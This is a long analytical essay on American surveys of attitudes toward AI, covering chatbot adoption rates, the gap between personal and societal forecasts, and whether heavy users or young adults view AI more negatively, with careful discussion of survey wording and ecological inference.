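A simpler explanation for the difference between the two forecasts is that Americans tend to think they are doing better than the country is, regardless of AI. In January 2025, according to Gallup's *New Low in U.S. 'Very Satisfied' With Personal Life*, 81% were satisfied with their personal life and 20% with the way things were going in the United States. Gallup has found people more satisfied with their own lives than with the country since it first asked both questions in 1979, and describes the same pattern for crime, health care, education and the economy.

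Money is a good test of whether people rate society worse than their own lives, because the national economy is largely the sum of everyone's finances. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) reports that in October 2025, 73% of adults were at least doing okay financially, 45% rated their local economy good or excellent, and 26% said the same of the national economy. In 2019 these figures were 75%, 63% and 50%. The gap between the first and last figures grew from 25 points to 47 while people's own finances hardly changed, so the size of such a gap isn't fixed.

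Politics accounts for some of the gap between people's views of society and of their own lives. In Gallup's January 2026 data, which Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government* analyses, 80% of Democrats were satisfied with their personal life but only 3% with the way things were going in the country. People's satisfaction with the country has long depended on whether their party holds the White House.

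These polls measure satisfaction with the present. People know their own situation from experience and their country's mostly from the news, and neither source helps much in predicting the next 20 years. Psychologists have studied forecasts by asking people to list events they can imagine happening. In *Staying positive in a dystopian future* (2018), Shrikanth and colleagues ran studies in which 691 participants listed things they were excited or worried about in their own future and in their country's. Americans listed more good events than bad ones for themselves and more bad ones than good ones for the country, and a Canadian sample did the same. *Beyond the perception of present economic inequality* describes a similar result for economic risks. People were pessimistic about how many families in their country would have economic problems, but not about having such problems themselves.

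A later study, *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation* (Yamashiro, Liu and Zhang, 2022), found a smaller gap. Its 435 American and 477 British participants had one minute for each list. On average, positive events made up 48% of those the Americans imagined for themselves and 39% of those they imagined for their country. For the Britons, the figures were 47% and 34%. The study took place in March and April 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 lockdowns, which may be why the usual optimism about one's own future was missing. A follow-up with 101 people in April 2022 also found no such optimism, and pessimism about the nation was as clear as before.

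Pew asked about society and then immediately about the respondent, which might have encouraged people to compare the two. In the follow-up, Yamashiro and colleagues mixed the personal and national prompts for half of their participants and separated them for the other half, and found no measurable difference in the balance of good and bad events. With only 101 participants, though, they could easily have missed a small effect.

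*Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright* (Wang, Mert and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant gap between Chinese participants' expectations for themselves and for their country. Each participant imagined events for either themselves or China, but not both, and rated them from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). For events 10 to 15 years away, 226 students gave average ratings of 5.36 for themselves and 5.67 for the country, while 220 other adults gave averages of 5.74 and 5.79. Earlier research on Chinese participants had suggested strong national identity and positively framed news as reasons. National pessimism evidently isn't universal, but the United States is one of the countries where researchers have repeatedly found it.

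### How much general gloom could explain

To make these gaps easier to compare with the one for AI, the table puts them on roughly the same scale. It gives the positive share among people who took a side in the polls, and the positive share of the events that Americans listed in the psychological study.

| Subject | Oneself | Country or society | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's impact over 20 years (Pew, February 2026) | 43% | 29% | 14 points |
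| Imagined future events (Yamashiro and colleagues, 2020) | 48% | 39% | 9 points |
| Own finances and national economy (Federal Reserve, October 2025) | 73% | 26% | 47 points |
| Satisfaction with the present (Gallup, January 2025) | 83% | 21% | 62 points |

The gap for AI is somewhat larger than the gap for imagined events, which is the closest match because it also concerns the future, and far smaller than the gaps for satisfaction and money. Ordinary pessimism about the country could therefore account for all 14 points, even if nobody in Pew's sample had weighed private benefits against collective harms. However, none of these studies asked about AI, so they can't confirm that explanation.

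General gloom explains much less well why the forecasts for AI are so negative in the first place. Americans are usually cheerful about their own lives, yet more of them expect AI to affect them badly than well. They aren't that pessimistic about the country's future either. *On the Country's 250th Anniversary* (Smith, Cooperman and Deane, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,592 adults from April 2026 in which 48% were optimistic about the future of the United States and 51% were pessimistic. Asked about the year 2050, 43% expected a stronger economy and 55% a weaker one. Political division drew the most pessimistic answers, but 33% still expected the country to become less divided. The 29% for AI and society is lower than any of these optimistic shares. The comparison is rough because the questions about 2050 offered no mixed answer, but it suggests that people are gloomier about AI than about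 the country.

The answers about medical care also don't fit well with the idea that people just project their mood about the nation onto AI. When Pew asked about AI's impact on medical care in the United States, 44% expected it to be positive and 19% expected it to be negative. Americans can be pessimistic about the country and still expect AI to help it in areas where they can see how it would.

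The two explanations also differ on who should show the gap. If the gap comes from private benefits, chatbot users should be noticeably more hopeful about themselves than about society, while people who get nothing from chatbots should give much the same answer to both questions. If it comes from general pessimism about the country, it should be about as wide among people who have never used a chatbot as among those who have.

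## Who uses AI and how much use has grown

To find out whether chatbot users see AI differently from everyone else, one first has to settle who counts as a user. Pew measured use in four ways in the February 2026 survey, and the results run from 24% to 60% of adults:

| What people reported | Share of US adults |
| --- | --- |
| Ever reading AI summaries at the top of search results | 60% |
| Ever using a chatbot | 49% |
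| Interacting with AI several times a day or more | 36% |
| Using a chatbot about once a day or more | 24% |

Of the 49% of adults who use chatbots, 31% use one less often than several times a week, according to Pew Research Center. Among all adults, 4% use one almost constantly, 12% several times a day and 8% about once a day.

At least 11% of adults read AI search summaries but don't use a chatbot. If reading the summaries counts as using AI, more than a fifth of the people Pew counts as non-users do use it. Only 16% of adults use a chatbot several times a day or more, so at least 20% believe they interact with AI that often but use a chatbot less often or not at all. Some of their contact with AI must come from other sources.

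People can also use AI without knowing it. They choose to open a chatbot, but search engines show AI summaries whether or not users want them, and one in ten adults weren't sure if they had ever read one. Even more were unsure about AI in their health care. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that in the June 2026 survey, 16% said a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% weren't sure.

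AI experts think Americans interact with AI much more often than Americans themselves report. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial intelligence in daily life* that 79% of the experts they surveyed thought people in the United States interacted with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of adults said this about themselves. Both figures are estimates, and they depend on what counts as interacting. If scrolling through an AI-sorted social media feed counts, almost everyone with a smartphone qualifies.

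### What people think AI is

In a question new in February 2026, Pew asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, 7% named images and videos, and 6% named generative AI or large language models, the technology behind chatbots. About 4% gave a negative opinion of AI instead of naming a technology. Only 2% named virtual assistants, although 35% have a smart speaker.

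Most people didn't name chatbots first. Some of the 40% who expected AI to have a negative impact on society may have been thinking of killer robots, and others of ChatGPT.

Pew has also asked since 2022 how often people interact with AI, and the results over the years are a little strange:

| Survey | Interact with AI several times a day or more |
| --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 28% |
| February 2024 | 22% |
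| August 2024 | 27% |
| June 2025 | 31% |
| February 2026 | 36% |

People's actual contact with AI almost certainly did not fall during 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out. Perhaps people came to think of AI as chatbots and stopped counting things like voice assistants. Pew asked for "just your impression", which can change when a company labels an existing feature "AI".

The figure has risen nine points since August 2024, but Pew also changed the questionnaire in 2026. It dropped its opening definition of AI, which had mentioned recognising speech and pictures, and added the open question. Without those examples, people probably thought of fewer everyday uses, which would have lowered the 2026 figure. The rise is therefore probably real, but it shows only that more people notice AI in their day, not how much of that is new use.

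### From 33% to 49%

Pew's headline growth figure is a rise from 33% of adults in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. A 16-point difference is too large to be due to chance in samples of more than 5,000 people, but Pew changed the question in two ways between the surveys.

Pew asked people in 2024 whether they had "ever used" a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back would answer yes to the first question but no to the second. The new wording therefore lowers the 2026 figure and makes the growth look smaller than it was.

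The other change works in the opposite direction. In 2024, Pew put the question only to people who had heard at least a little about chatbots and counted the remaining 28% as non-users. A few of them may have used a chatbot without knowing the term, for instance through a Copilot button at work. In 2026, Pew asked everyone, including the 13% who had heard nothing about chatbots, so such people could report using one.

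Suppose Pew had asked everyone in both years whether they had ever used a chatbot. Then

growth = 16 + L − U

where L is the percentage of adults in 2026 who had tried a chatbot but no longer used one, and U is the percentage in 2024 who had heard nothing about chatbots but would have said they had used one. If one in ten of the 28% would have said yes, U is 2.8, and the growth is still about 13 points even if nobody had given up on chatbots. With 5% of adults in the lapsed group, it would be about 18 points. For the growth to disappear, at least 57% of the people who had heard nothing about chatbots would have to have used one, which is absurd.

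Pew's 2026 poll didn't measure how many Americans had tried chatbots and stopped, but a YouGov poll taken a few days earlier, in mid-February, suggests that some had. YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly. The 63% may be higher than Pew's 49% partly because YouGov used an opt-in panel and asked about "AI" instead of chatbots, but some of the difference probably comes from people who tried AI and stopped. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, wrote for ABC News that 49% "have used" chatbots before, but that wording comes from Pew's 2024 question, and the 49% comes from its 2026 question about current use.

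Pew's figures for ChatGPT alone go back further and include three surveys with the same wording:

| Survey | Use ChatGPT | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | 18% | "Ever used", asked of those who had heard of it |
| February–March 2024 | 23% | Same |
| February–March 2025 | 34% | Same |
| February 2026 | 44% | "Ever use", in a list of chatbots, asked of everyone |

The share using chatbots rose by 16 points between July 2023 and early 2025 with no change in the question, so that growth doesn't depend on the new wording. The latest rise, of 10 points, does span the change in wording, and the same two changes affect it in opposite directions. It is about as large as the 11-point rise before it, as one would expect if use kept growing steadily and the wording made little difference.

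The only clean comparison since February 2026 comes from June, when Pew repeated its new question and measured use at 51%, up from 49%. That rise is within the margin of error. Use would have risen by about 3.5 points in those four months at the average pace since August 2024, and the June result is compatible with that too, so it doesn't show whether growth has slowed.

### Other surveys of use

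Most other pollsters' 2026 totals for AI use are higher than Pew's. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 adults from a randomly recruited panel in March for the research group Epoch AI. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) reports results from May, and USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* describes a Census Bureau survey from June 2025.

| Source | Date | What counted as use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
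| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Ever using a chatbot | 49% |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | Same | 51% |
| YouGov | February 2026 | Having used AI | 63% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | Using an AI service in the past week | 50% |
| SSRS | May 2026 | Using an AI platform in the past week | 65% |
| USAFacts | June 2025 | Anyone in the household using AI in the past two months | 57% |

As many people told Ipsos they had used AI in the past week as say they ever use a chatbot, probably because Ipsos asked about "AI services" and many people included search engines. Among those who said they had used Google's Gemini, 47% had seen an AI summary at the top of ordinary search results, and 39% had typed a question into Gemini itself. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) explains that this follow-up question was meant to check answers about AI that companies bundle into other products. People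 could pick several answers, so one can't simply subtract the 47%. For ChatGPT, which people mostly have to seek out, Ipsos found that 31% had used it in the past week, below the 44% who told Pew they ever use it.

The 15-point difference between the Ipsos poll in March and the SSRS poll in May is too large to be explained by two months of growth, since Pew found a rise of only two points between February and June. It more likely reflects how the two firms asked the question. Even one pollster's results can be hard to compare over time. When Epoch AI started a monthly tracker in October, it warned that the new wording might affect comparisons with its polls from March and July.

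The surveys disagree most about daily use. In the Ipsos poll, 16% of past-week users had used AI on six or seven days, or 8% of all adults, a third of Pew's 24%. The two polls agree almost perfectly on less frequent use. About 33% of adults told Ipsos they had used AI on at least two days that week, and 34% told Pew they use a chatbot several times a week or more. Someone who uses a chatbot every working day would naturally tell Pew "about once a day" but count five days for Ipsos. People may also overstate their habits when they describe a typical week instead of counting the days of the last one. Pew's 24% is best read as the share who consider a chatbot part of their daily routine. It may be a small part for many of them, since 62% of Ipsos's users did only one or two quick tasks on their busiest day.

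Surveys of workers also show that AI use has grown. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports that in a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February, 50% used AI in their work, up from 21% in mid-2023, and 13% used it daily. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives a higher figure for daily use at work, 23% in November 2025, up from 15% that April. The share who never used AI at work fell from 58% to 45% over the same period. All these figures are self-reported, so they leave out any AI use that people don't recognise.

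### What people use chatbots for

Looking things up is by far the most common use in the figures from Gottfried and colleagues:

| Purpose | Chatbot users | All adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% |
| Tasks at work (employed people only) | 63% | 38% |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 25% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 48% | 24% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% |
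| Diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% |
| News | 27% | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |
| Companionship | 8% | 4% |

Many people come to use chatbots through work. Sixty percent of employed adults use one for some purpose, while Pew's figures imply that only about a third of other adults do. Still, among employed people in the Ipsos poll who had used AI that week, 46% used it mostly for personal matters and 26% mostly for work. One in five said AI now does parts of their job that they once did themselves.

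Ipsos found that 59% of AI users had used AI for writing, which is not on Pew's list. More than half had also used it for advice or learning, and for coming up with ideas. Only 9% had used an AI agent, a system that completes tasks on its own.

The share of people who report using chatbots for a purpose depends on how finely a poll divides that purpose. In February, 20% of adults said they used chatbots for medical advice. In June, Pew asked about eight specific health purposes, and Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 28% to get health information quickly. Total chatbot use barely changed between February and June. A person who pastes in a lab result to find out what it means may not think of that as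 getting medical advice. Nearly all the people who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, though only 47% called it very or extremely helpful.

### The half who don't use them

Non-users are mostly people who don't want a chatbot, and fewer say they can't work one. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, asked them about five possible reasons:

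| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Non-users gave almost two major reasons each on average, so the groups citing different reasons overlap. At least 14% gave both lack of interest and privacy as major reasons. Lack of interest is also hard to interpret because it can result from the other reasons, such as expecting AI to give wrong answers.

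Some non-users had heard nothing about chatbots, so they can't have rejected them. Adults who had heard nothing made up 13% of the population, and would be about a quarter of all non-users if almost none of them use a chatbot. Pew asked them for their reasons along with the other non-users. Non-users are also older than users on average, and 77% of people aged 65 and over don't use chatbots.

Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said "not at all likely". Only 5% thought it very or extremely likely, and 16% somewhat likely. If both of those groups started and no current user stopped, about 60% of adults would use chatbots by February 2027. If only the 5% started, the figure would be about 52%, roughly where it already stood in June. But some people who don't plan to use a chatbot may start when their employer adds one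 to their work software.

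## Do the heaviest users think worst of AI?

Young adults use chatbots a great deal and are more negative about AI than older people, so it is tempting to conclude that people like AI less the more they use it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reported the two facts together: most adults under 30 use chatbots, and they are also the most skeptical about AI's future impact. Pew drew no conclusion about users in general, but a reader can easily do so. The argument would be:

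1. Adults under 30 are the heaviest users of AI.
2. Adults under 30 think worst of AI.
3. So the heaviest users of AI think worst of it.

### How the age groups compare

The last column of the table includes only people who took a side, because 21% of people aged 65 and over weren't sure about AI's impact on society, compared with 8% of those under 30.

| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Use daily, 2026 | Positive share | Negative share | Positive among side-takers |
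| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | 14% | 48% | 23% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | 17% | 39% | 30% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | 18% | 38% | 32% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% | 15% | 35% | 30% |

In 2024, adults under 30 were clearly the most likely to use chatbots. By 2026, people in their 30s and 40s had almost caught up. The remaining five-point difference is about as large as the margin of error for that comparison, and the older group's three-point lead in daily use could also be chance. The two groups are also very close on use several times a day or more, at 21% and 23%. The clearer divide is at age 50, with people under 50 using chatbots much more than people over 50.

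Adults under 30, who use chatbots the most, are the least likely to expect AI to have a positive impact, at 14%. But the share is only one point higher among people over 65, who use chatbots the least, and that difference is well within the margin of error. Adults under 30 are also nine points more likely than those aged 30 to 49 to expect a negative impact, a difference that exceeds the margin of error of about five points.

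Young adults use chatbots a lot and are unusually negative about AI, but the other age groups don't fit the idea that use turns people against it. Daily use is 34% among 30–49-year-olds and 7% among over-65s, yet in both groups 30% of those who took a side were positive. If using chatbots made people dislike AI, the over-65s should be noticeably more positive.

### Why group figures can't settle it

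Young people use AI more and like it less. Concluding from this that users like AI less is an ecological inference, a conclusion about individuals drawn from differences between groups, and it can be wrong even when every group figure is right. Pew could check it directly because it interviewed 2,605 chatbot users and 2,502 non-users in February, with a margin of error of ±2.2 points for each group. But its published breakdown of the society question doesn't give results for either group.

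Without that row, the figures for an age group leave a lot open. If u is the share of the group who use chatbots, a is the positive share among its users and b is the positive share among its non-users, then

group's positive share = u × a + (1 − u) × b

Pew published the share of adults under 30 who use AI (66%) and the share who expect it to have a positive impact (14%). These figures are compatible with either users or non-users being more positive. The total would be 14% if 21% of young users and no young non-users expected a positive impact, or, at the other extreme, if no young users and 41% of young non-users did.

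An invented example shows how users could be more hopeful than non-users at every age and still produce Pew's figures:

| | Young | Old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who use chatbots | 66% | 23% |
| Positive share among users | 18% | 30% |
| Positive share among non-users | 6% | 10.5% |
| Hopeful users, as a share of the age group | 11.9% | 6.9% |
| Hopeful non-users, as a share of the age group | 2.0% | 8.1% |
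| Total positive share | 14% | 15% |

In this example, users are about three times as likely as non-users of the same age to expect a positive impact. The young group has almost three times as many users as the old group but is still slightly less hopeful overall, because young people here are less hopeful than old people with the same chatbot habits, and this outweighs their greater use of chatbots. If the two groups were equally large, 21% of all users and 9% of all non-users would be hopeful.

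Other invented numbers would give the opposite result. Suppose 12% of young users and 18% of young non-users are hopeful, along with 9% of old users and 17% of old non-users. The totals are again 14% for the young and 15% for the old, but now users are less hopeful than non-users in both age groups.

### Sex, ethnicity and income

Age is only one way to divide the country. Gottfried and colleagues also published figures by sex, ethnicity, income and party:

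| Group | Use chatbots | Positive for society | Negative for society | Positive for oneself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 49% | 16% | 40% | 23% |
| Men | 50% | 22% | 36% | 29% |
| Women | 47% | 11% | 43% | 17% |
| White | 46% | 15% | 43% | 21% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 18% | 36% | 23% |
| Black | 49% | 15% | 35% | 20% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 70% | 30% | 24% | 41% |
| Lower income | 41% | 14% | 40% | 17% |
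| Middle income | 49% | 16% | 42% | 22% |
| Upper income | 66% | 23% | 33% | 34% |
| Republican or leaning Republican | 49% | 19% | 37% | 25% |
| Democratic or leaning Democratic | 50% | 14% | 43% | 21% |

Asian adults use chatbots more than any other group in the table and are also the most hopeful about AI. Roughly half of them use a chatbot every day. Pew found the same pattern after accounting for gender, age, income and education, so it isn't just a result of Asian adults being younger or richer than average.

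Upper-income adults, whose families earn the equivalent of more than $155,600 a year for a household of three, also have a high rate of chatbot use and are relatively hopeful about AI. The same share of them use chatbots as of adults under 30, but 23% expect AI to have a positive impact on society, compared with 14% of adults under 30. More upper-income adults expect AI to affect them personally in a positive way (34%) than in a negative way (24%). Among adults under 30, 20% expect a positive personal impact and 37% a negative one.

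Someone who looked only at income or ethnicity might conclude that using AI makes people like it, but that would be the same mistake in reverse. Suppose the positive shares among users and among non-users were the same in every group, so that groups differed only in how many users they had. One could then work out how much more hopeful users are by dividing the difference in positive share by the difference in use:

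- Comparing adults under 30 with those over 65 makes users 2 points less hopeful than non-users.
- Comparing upper-income with lower-income adults makes users 36 points more hopeful.
- Comparing Asian with White adults makes users about 63 points more hopeful.

These results contradict each other, and the last one is impossible because a 63-point difference would put the positive share among White non-users at about −14%. So the groups must differ in their views of AI for reasons other than how many of their members use it.

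Women's use of chatbots has nearly caught up with men's, but women are still about half as likely to expect AI to have a positive impact. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot in 2024, compared with 50% and 47% by 2026. In Pew's August 2024 survey, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States. In February 2026, 22% of men and 11% of women expected a positive impact on society. Lower use therefore can't have been the main reason women were less hopeful.

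Men still use chatbots more often, with 27% using one daily compared with 20% of women. About 70% of male users also say chatbots help their productivity, compared with a little over half of female users. Perhaps women's jobs give them less use for a chatbot, or women are more cautious in judging whether it helped.

### What users and non-users answer

Surveys that split opinion by use avoid the problem of inferring it from groups. The Annenberg Public Policy Center broke down the answers to its question about AI's national impact, which closely resembles Pew's, by how often people had used AI in the past month:

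| Use of AI in the past month | Positive, Feb–Mar 2026 | Negative, Feb–Mar 2026 | Positive, Jun–Jul 2026 | Negative, Jun–Jul 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 11% | 46% | 9% | 54% |
| From once or twice to a few times | 15% | 47% | 14% | 40% |
| Many times or almost every day | 23% | 34% | 29% | 29% |

In both surveys, the heaviest users were the most hopeful and the least negative. In the summer survey, the share who were positive about AI was 20 points higher among the heaviest users than among people who never used it, and chance could account for only about seven of those points.

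In the same summer survey, adults under 30 were the least hopeful age group, with 11% expecting a positive impact and 47% a negative one. So young adults were gloomier than other people and heavy users were more hopeful, as in the first invented example. Annenberg's heavy users weren't especially young. Fourteen percent of adults under 30 had used AI almost every day in the past month, compared with 23% of those aged 30 to 49.

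Even among heavy users, more people expected a negative impact than a positive one in the spring, and by the summer they were evenly split. Heavy users seem to see more good in AI than non-users do, but not much less harm. For medical research, 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users expected a positive impact. The figures were 44% and 14% for education, and 36% and 12% for the effectiveness of government services. But 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected a negative impact on jobs, and 69% and 68% expected one on personal privacy.

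This would explain why some polls find almost no difference between users and other people. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI in July 2026, compared with half of all adults. The survey used an opt-in sample of 5,154 people. It asked about worry, and a person can worry about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm. Daily users were much more likely than others to say they understood the basics of AI, but when asked to judge 12 statements about it, they got 49% right on average, compared with 48% for the public as a whole. If heavy users are more hopeful, it probably isn't because they know more about the technology.

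A comparison within one generation comes closest to testing the original argument, since it keeps age roughly constant. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29, conducted with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures. It asked whether AI made them feel each of five emotions:

| AI makes me feel | Daily users | People who never use AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
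| Curious | 69% | 28% |
| Excited | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 2% |
| Anxious | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 18% | 59% |

Among young people, those who never use AI are the angry ones. They make up a fifth of the sample and lower the whole generation's average opinion of AI.

Gallup also found that daily users were 18 points less excited about AI than daily users had been a year earlier, and 11 points less hopeful, which fits the popular claim better. Evidently people can lose enthusiasm for AI even if they use it often. But young people's use of AI had hardly changed over that year, so an increase in use can't explain the fall. The daily users of 2026 may also include people who weren't daily users in 2025.

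Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* also found people who use AI daily or weekly far more favorable to it than people who use it less. Unlike Pew, Navigator found younger Americans more favorable too, with 63% of men under 55 viewing AI favorably compared with 49% of all adults. The two polls don't directly contradict each other, because Navigator's under-55 group includes both 25-year-olds and 50-year-olds. Navigator also asked for an overall opinion of AI, without mentioning the next 20 years.

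### Pew's own data

Pew releases its survey datasets to researchers, who can make the comparison that its reports leave out. Rafe and Das (2026) did so with the August 2024 survey, as a small part of their transport study, *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* They used a statistical model to compare the answers of users and non-users of generative AI who were alike in age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, region, type of area and political ideology.

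Users gave more hopeful answers than similar non-users. The coefficient for use was −0.539, on a scale where higher numbers mean a more negative forecast. In this kind of model, a user's odds of answering on the hopeful side of any point on the scale were about 1.7 times those of a similar non-user. For example, if 14% of non-users expected a positive impact, about 22% of otherwise similar users would.

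In the same model, women gave more negative answers than men after controlling for AI use, with a coefficient of 0.472. This supports the conclusion from the 2026 figures that use doesn't explain the difference between the sexes. Rafe and Das didn't apply Pew's survey weights in this analysis, so their results describe the sample better than the country.

These results allow an estimate of how chatbot users and non-users answered Pew's 2026 question, which Pew's table doesn't show. In Annenberg's spring survey, about 19% of people who had used AI in the past month expected a positive impact, compared with 11% of non-users. If the difference was similar in Pew's February survey, roughly 20% of chatbot users and 12% of non-users expected a positive impact on society. The odds ratio from 2024 gives nearly the same estimate. The estimate is rough because the three surveys define use differently,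 but it suggests that the heaviest users are more hopeful than average, and also that about four in five chatbot users don't expect AI to do society more good than harm.

### Does use change opinion, or opinion decide use?

None of these comparisons show that using AI makes people more hopeful. People who like AI are presumably more willing to try it, which could explain the whole difference.

The figures in the guess about Pew's survey could arise even if chatbots changed nobody's opinion. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 160 are hopeful about AI. If 61% of the hopeful people and 47% of the others start using a chatbot, 49% of the group become users. About 20% of the users and about 12% of the non-users are then hopeful, the same as in the guess.

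A third possibility is that something else affects both use and opinion. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' concern about the possible effects of AI varied with whether they had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, how much they trusted science in general, and whether they preferred caution or unrestricted innovation. Someone who trusts science and dislikes restrictions might both try new technology early and expect good things from it. Rafe and Das's model included political ideology, but its list of variables had no measure of trust in science.

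The two Annenberg surveys, which had mostly the same respondents, contain a hint that opinion influences use. The share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Among these non-users, the share with a negative opinion of AI rose from 46% to 54%, although it hardly changed among all adults. This would fit with some people who already disliked AI having stopped using it. However, the non-user groups were small, so the eight-point rise could be due to chance.

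National trends are not much help here because any effect of chatbot use on them would be so small. Suppose that starting to use a chatbot made people eight points more likely to expect a positive impact. Use rose by about 16 points between August 2024 and February 2026, so this effect would have raised the national positive share by only 1.3 points. Women's use rose by eight points more than men's, which would have narrowed the difference in their positive shares by about 0.6 points. Pew's surveys couldn't reliably detect either change.

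Studies that question the same people repeatedly are more informative. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) measured the attitudes of 114 people three times over more than a year. People rated themselves as increasingly dependent on AI, but both their positive and negative feelings about it weakened, as might happen with any tool they had got used to. The average score for positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65, and the score for negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17. Both scores rose slightly at first, then fell in the second half of the study. The study compared people only with their earlier selves, so events over that year could also have changed their attitudes.

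In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants who talked to a chatbot over several sessions rated it as increasingly competent and useful, and felt closer to it. Experience seems to have had less effect on the students in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), whose willingness to use AI in education changed little over the study. How their view of AI's risks changed depended on the type of risk, and the study suggests that direct experience may have made them more confident in AI's answers.

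However, people can think well of a chatbot and still expect AI to be bad for society, and good experiences with the product could make them more pessimistic. Someone who finds that ChatGPT can do half of their job has good reason to rate it as competent, and may worry more about employment for that reason.

A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would take people who don't use chatbots, give a random half of them free access and some reason to use it for a few months, and then ask everyone Pew's question. Because access was random, a difference between the halves would be an effect of use. If the true effect was a rise from 12% to 20%, a study with about 330 people in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

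A cheaper but less reliable test would compare workers who have to use AI with similar workers who don't use it. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. They didn't start using it simply because they liked it, so if they too were more hopeful than non-users, it would be harder to attribute the difference to their earlier opinions.

### Why young adults are more negative

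If use doesn't make young adults negative about AI, the clearest clues to what does come from Annenberg's questions about particular areas of life. The table shows the share of each age group that expects AI to have a negative impact on each area over the next ten years. The figures for some areas come from the spring survey and the rest from the summer survey.

| Area | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 65 and over |
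| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal privacy and data security | 72% | 72% | 64% |
| Employment and jobs | 69% | 57% | 50% |
| Environmental protection | 67% | 53% | 35% |
| Accuracy of news and information | 63% | 52% | 43% |
| Household utility costs | 53% | 43% | 25% |
| Creative arts | 53% | 50% | 32% |
| Mental health and well-being | 53% | 55% | 41% |
| Education and skills | 51% | 44% | 29% |
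| The economy | 45% | 44% | 29% |

Young adults were more negative than people over 65 about every area. This could be a sign of general pessimism, although they were no more negative than people aged 30 to 49 about privacy, mental health or the economy. The two younger groups differed most on the environment, jobs and the accuracy of news. Each survey had little more than 200 respondents under 30, so a difference between these two groups must be about ten points to clearly exceed chance.

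The environment stands out most. Adults under 30 were 14 points more likely than the next age group to expect a negative effect on it, and 32 points more likely than people over 65. They were also the most opposed to new data centers in their area, at 70% compared with 61% of all adults. Someone can find a chatbot useful every day and still object to the electricity it consumes.

Young people also worry about how AI affects their thinking. In Gallup's survey of 14- to 29-year-olds, 42% thought it would hurt their ability to think carefully about information, and 38% their ability to come up with new ideas. Eight in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that AI designed to finish tasks faster would make learning more difficult. Many of them are still at school or university, where students often learn by doing the work slowly, whereas older workers who get a chatbot to write a report have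 usually already learned how to write one.

The best evidence for the idea that using AI makes young people think worse of it comes from Pew's February 2026 survey. About 30% of chatbot users under 30 said chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with 23% of users aged 30 to 49, 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 9% of those over 65. But more of the users under 30, about 38%, said chatbots helped their creativity. Answers about productivity and relationships didn't differ much by age.

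Most Americans expect AI to cut jobs, and Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about this. Among employed respondents to Gallup's survey of young people, 48% said the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, and 15% said the opposite. Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, suggests in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that young people may be getting angrier because AI is reducing entry-level workers' prospects. He points out that the oldest members of Gen Z, who are the most likely to be starting careers, are the angriest.

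The Annenberg spring survey seems to contradict this, but it asked about losing a job one already has. Only 29% of adults under 30 were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49. Among people who were working, the figures were about 33% and 48%. A 23-year-old who has sent out a hundred applications, or who works in a café while looking for a first office job, could truthfully say they aren't worried about losing their current job to AI and still believe that AI has made the next one harder to get.

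## Has opinion become more negative since 2021?

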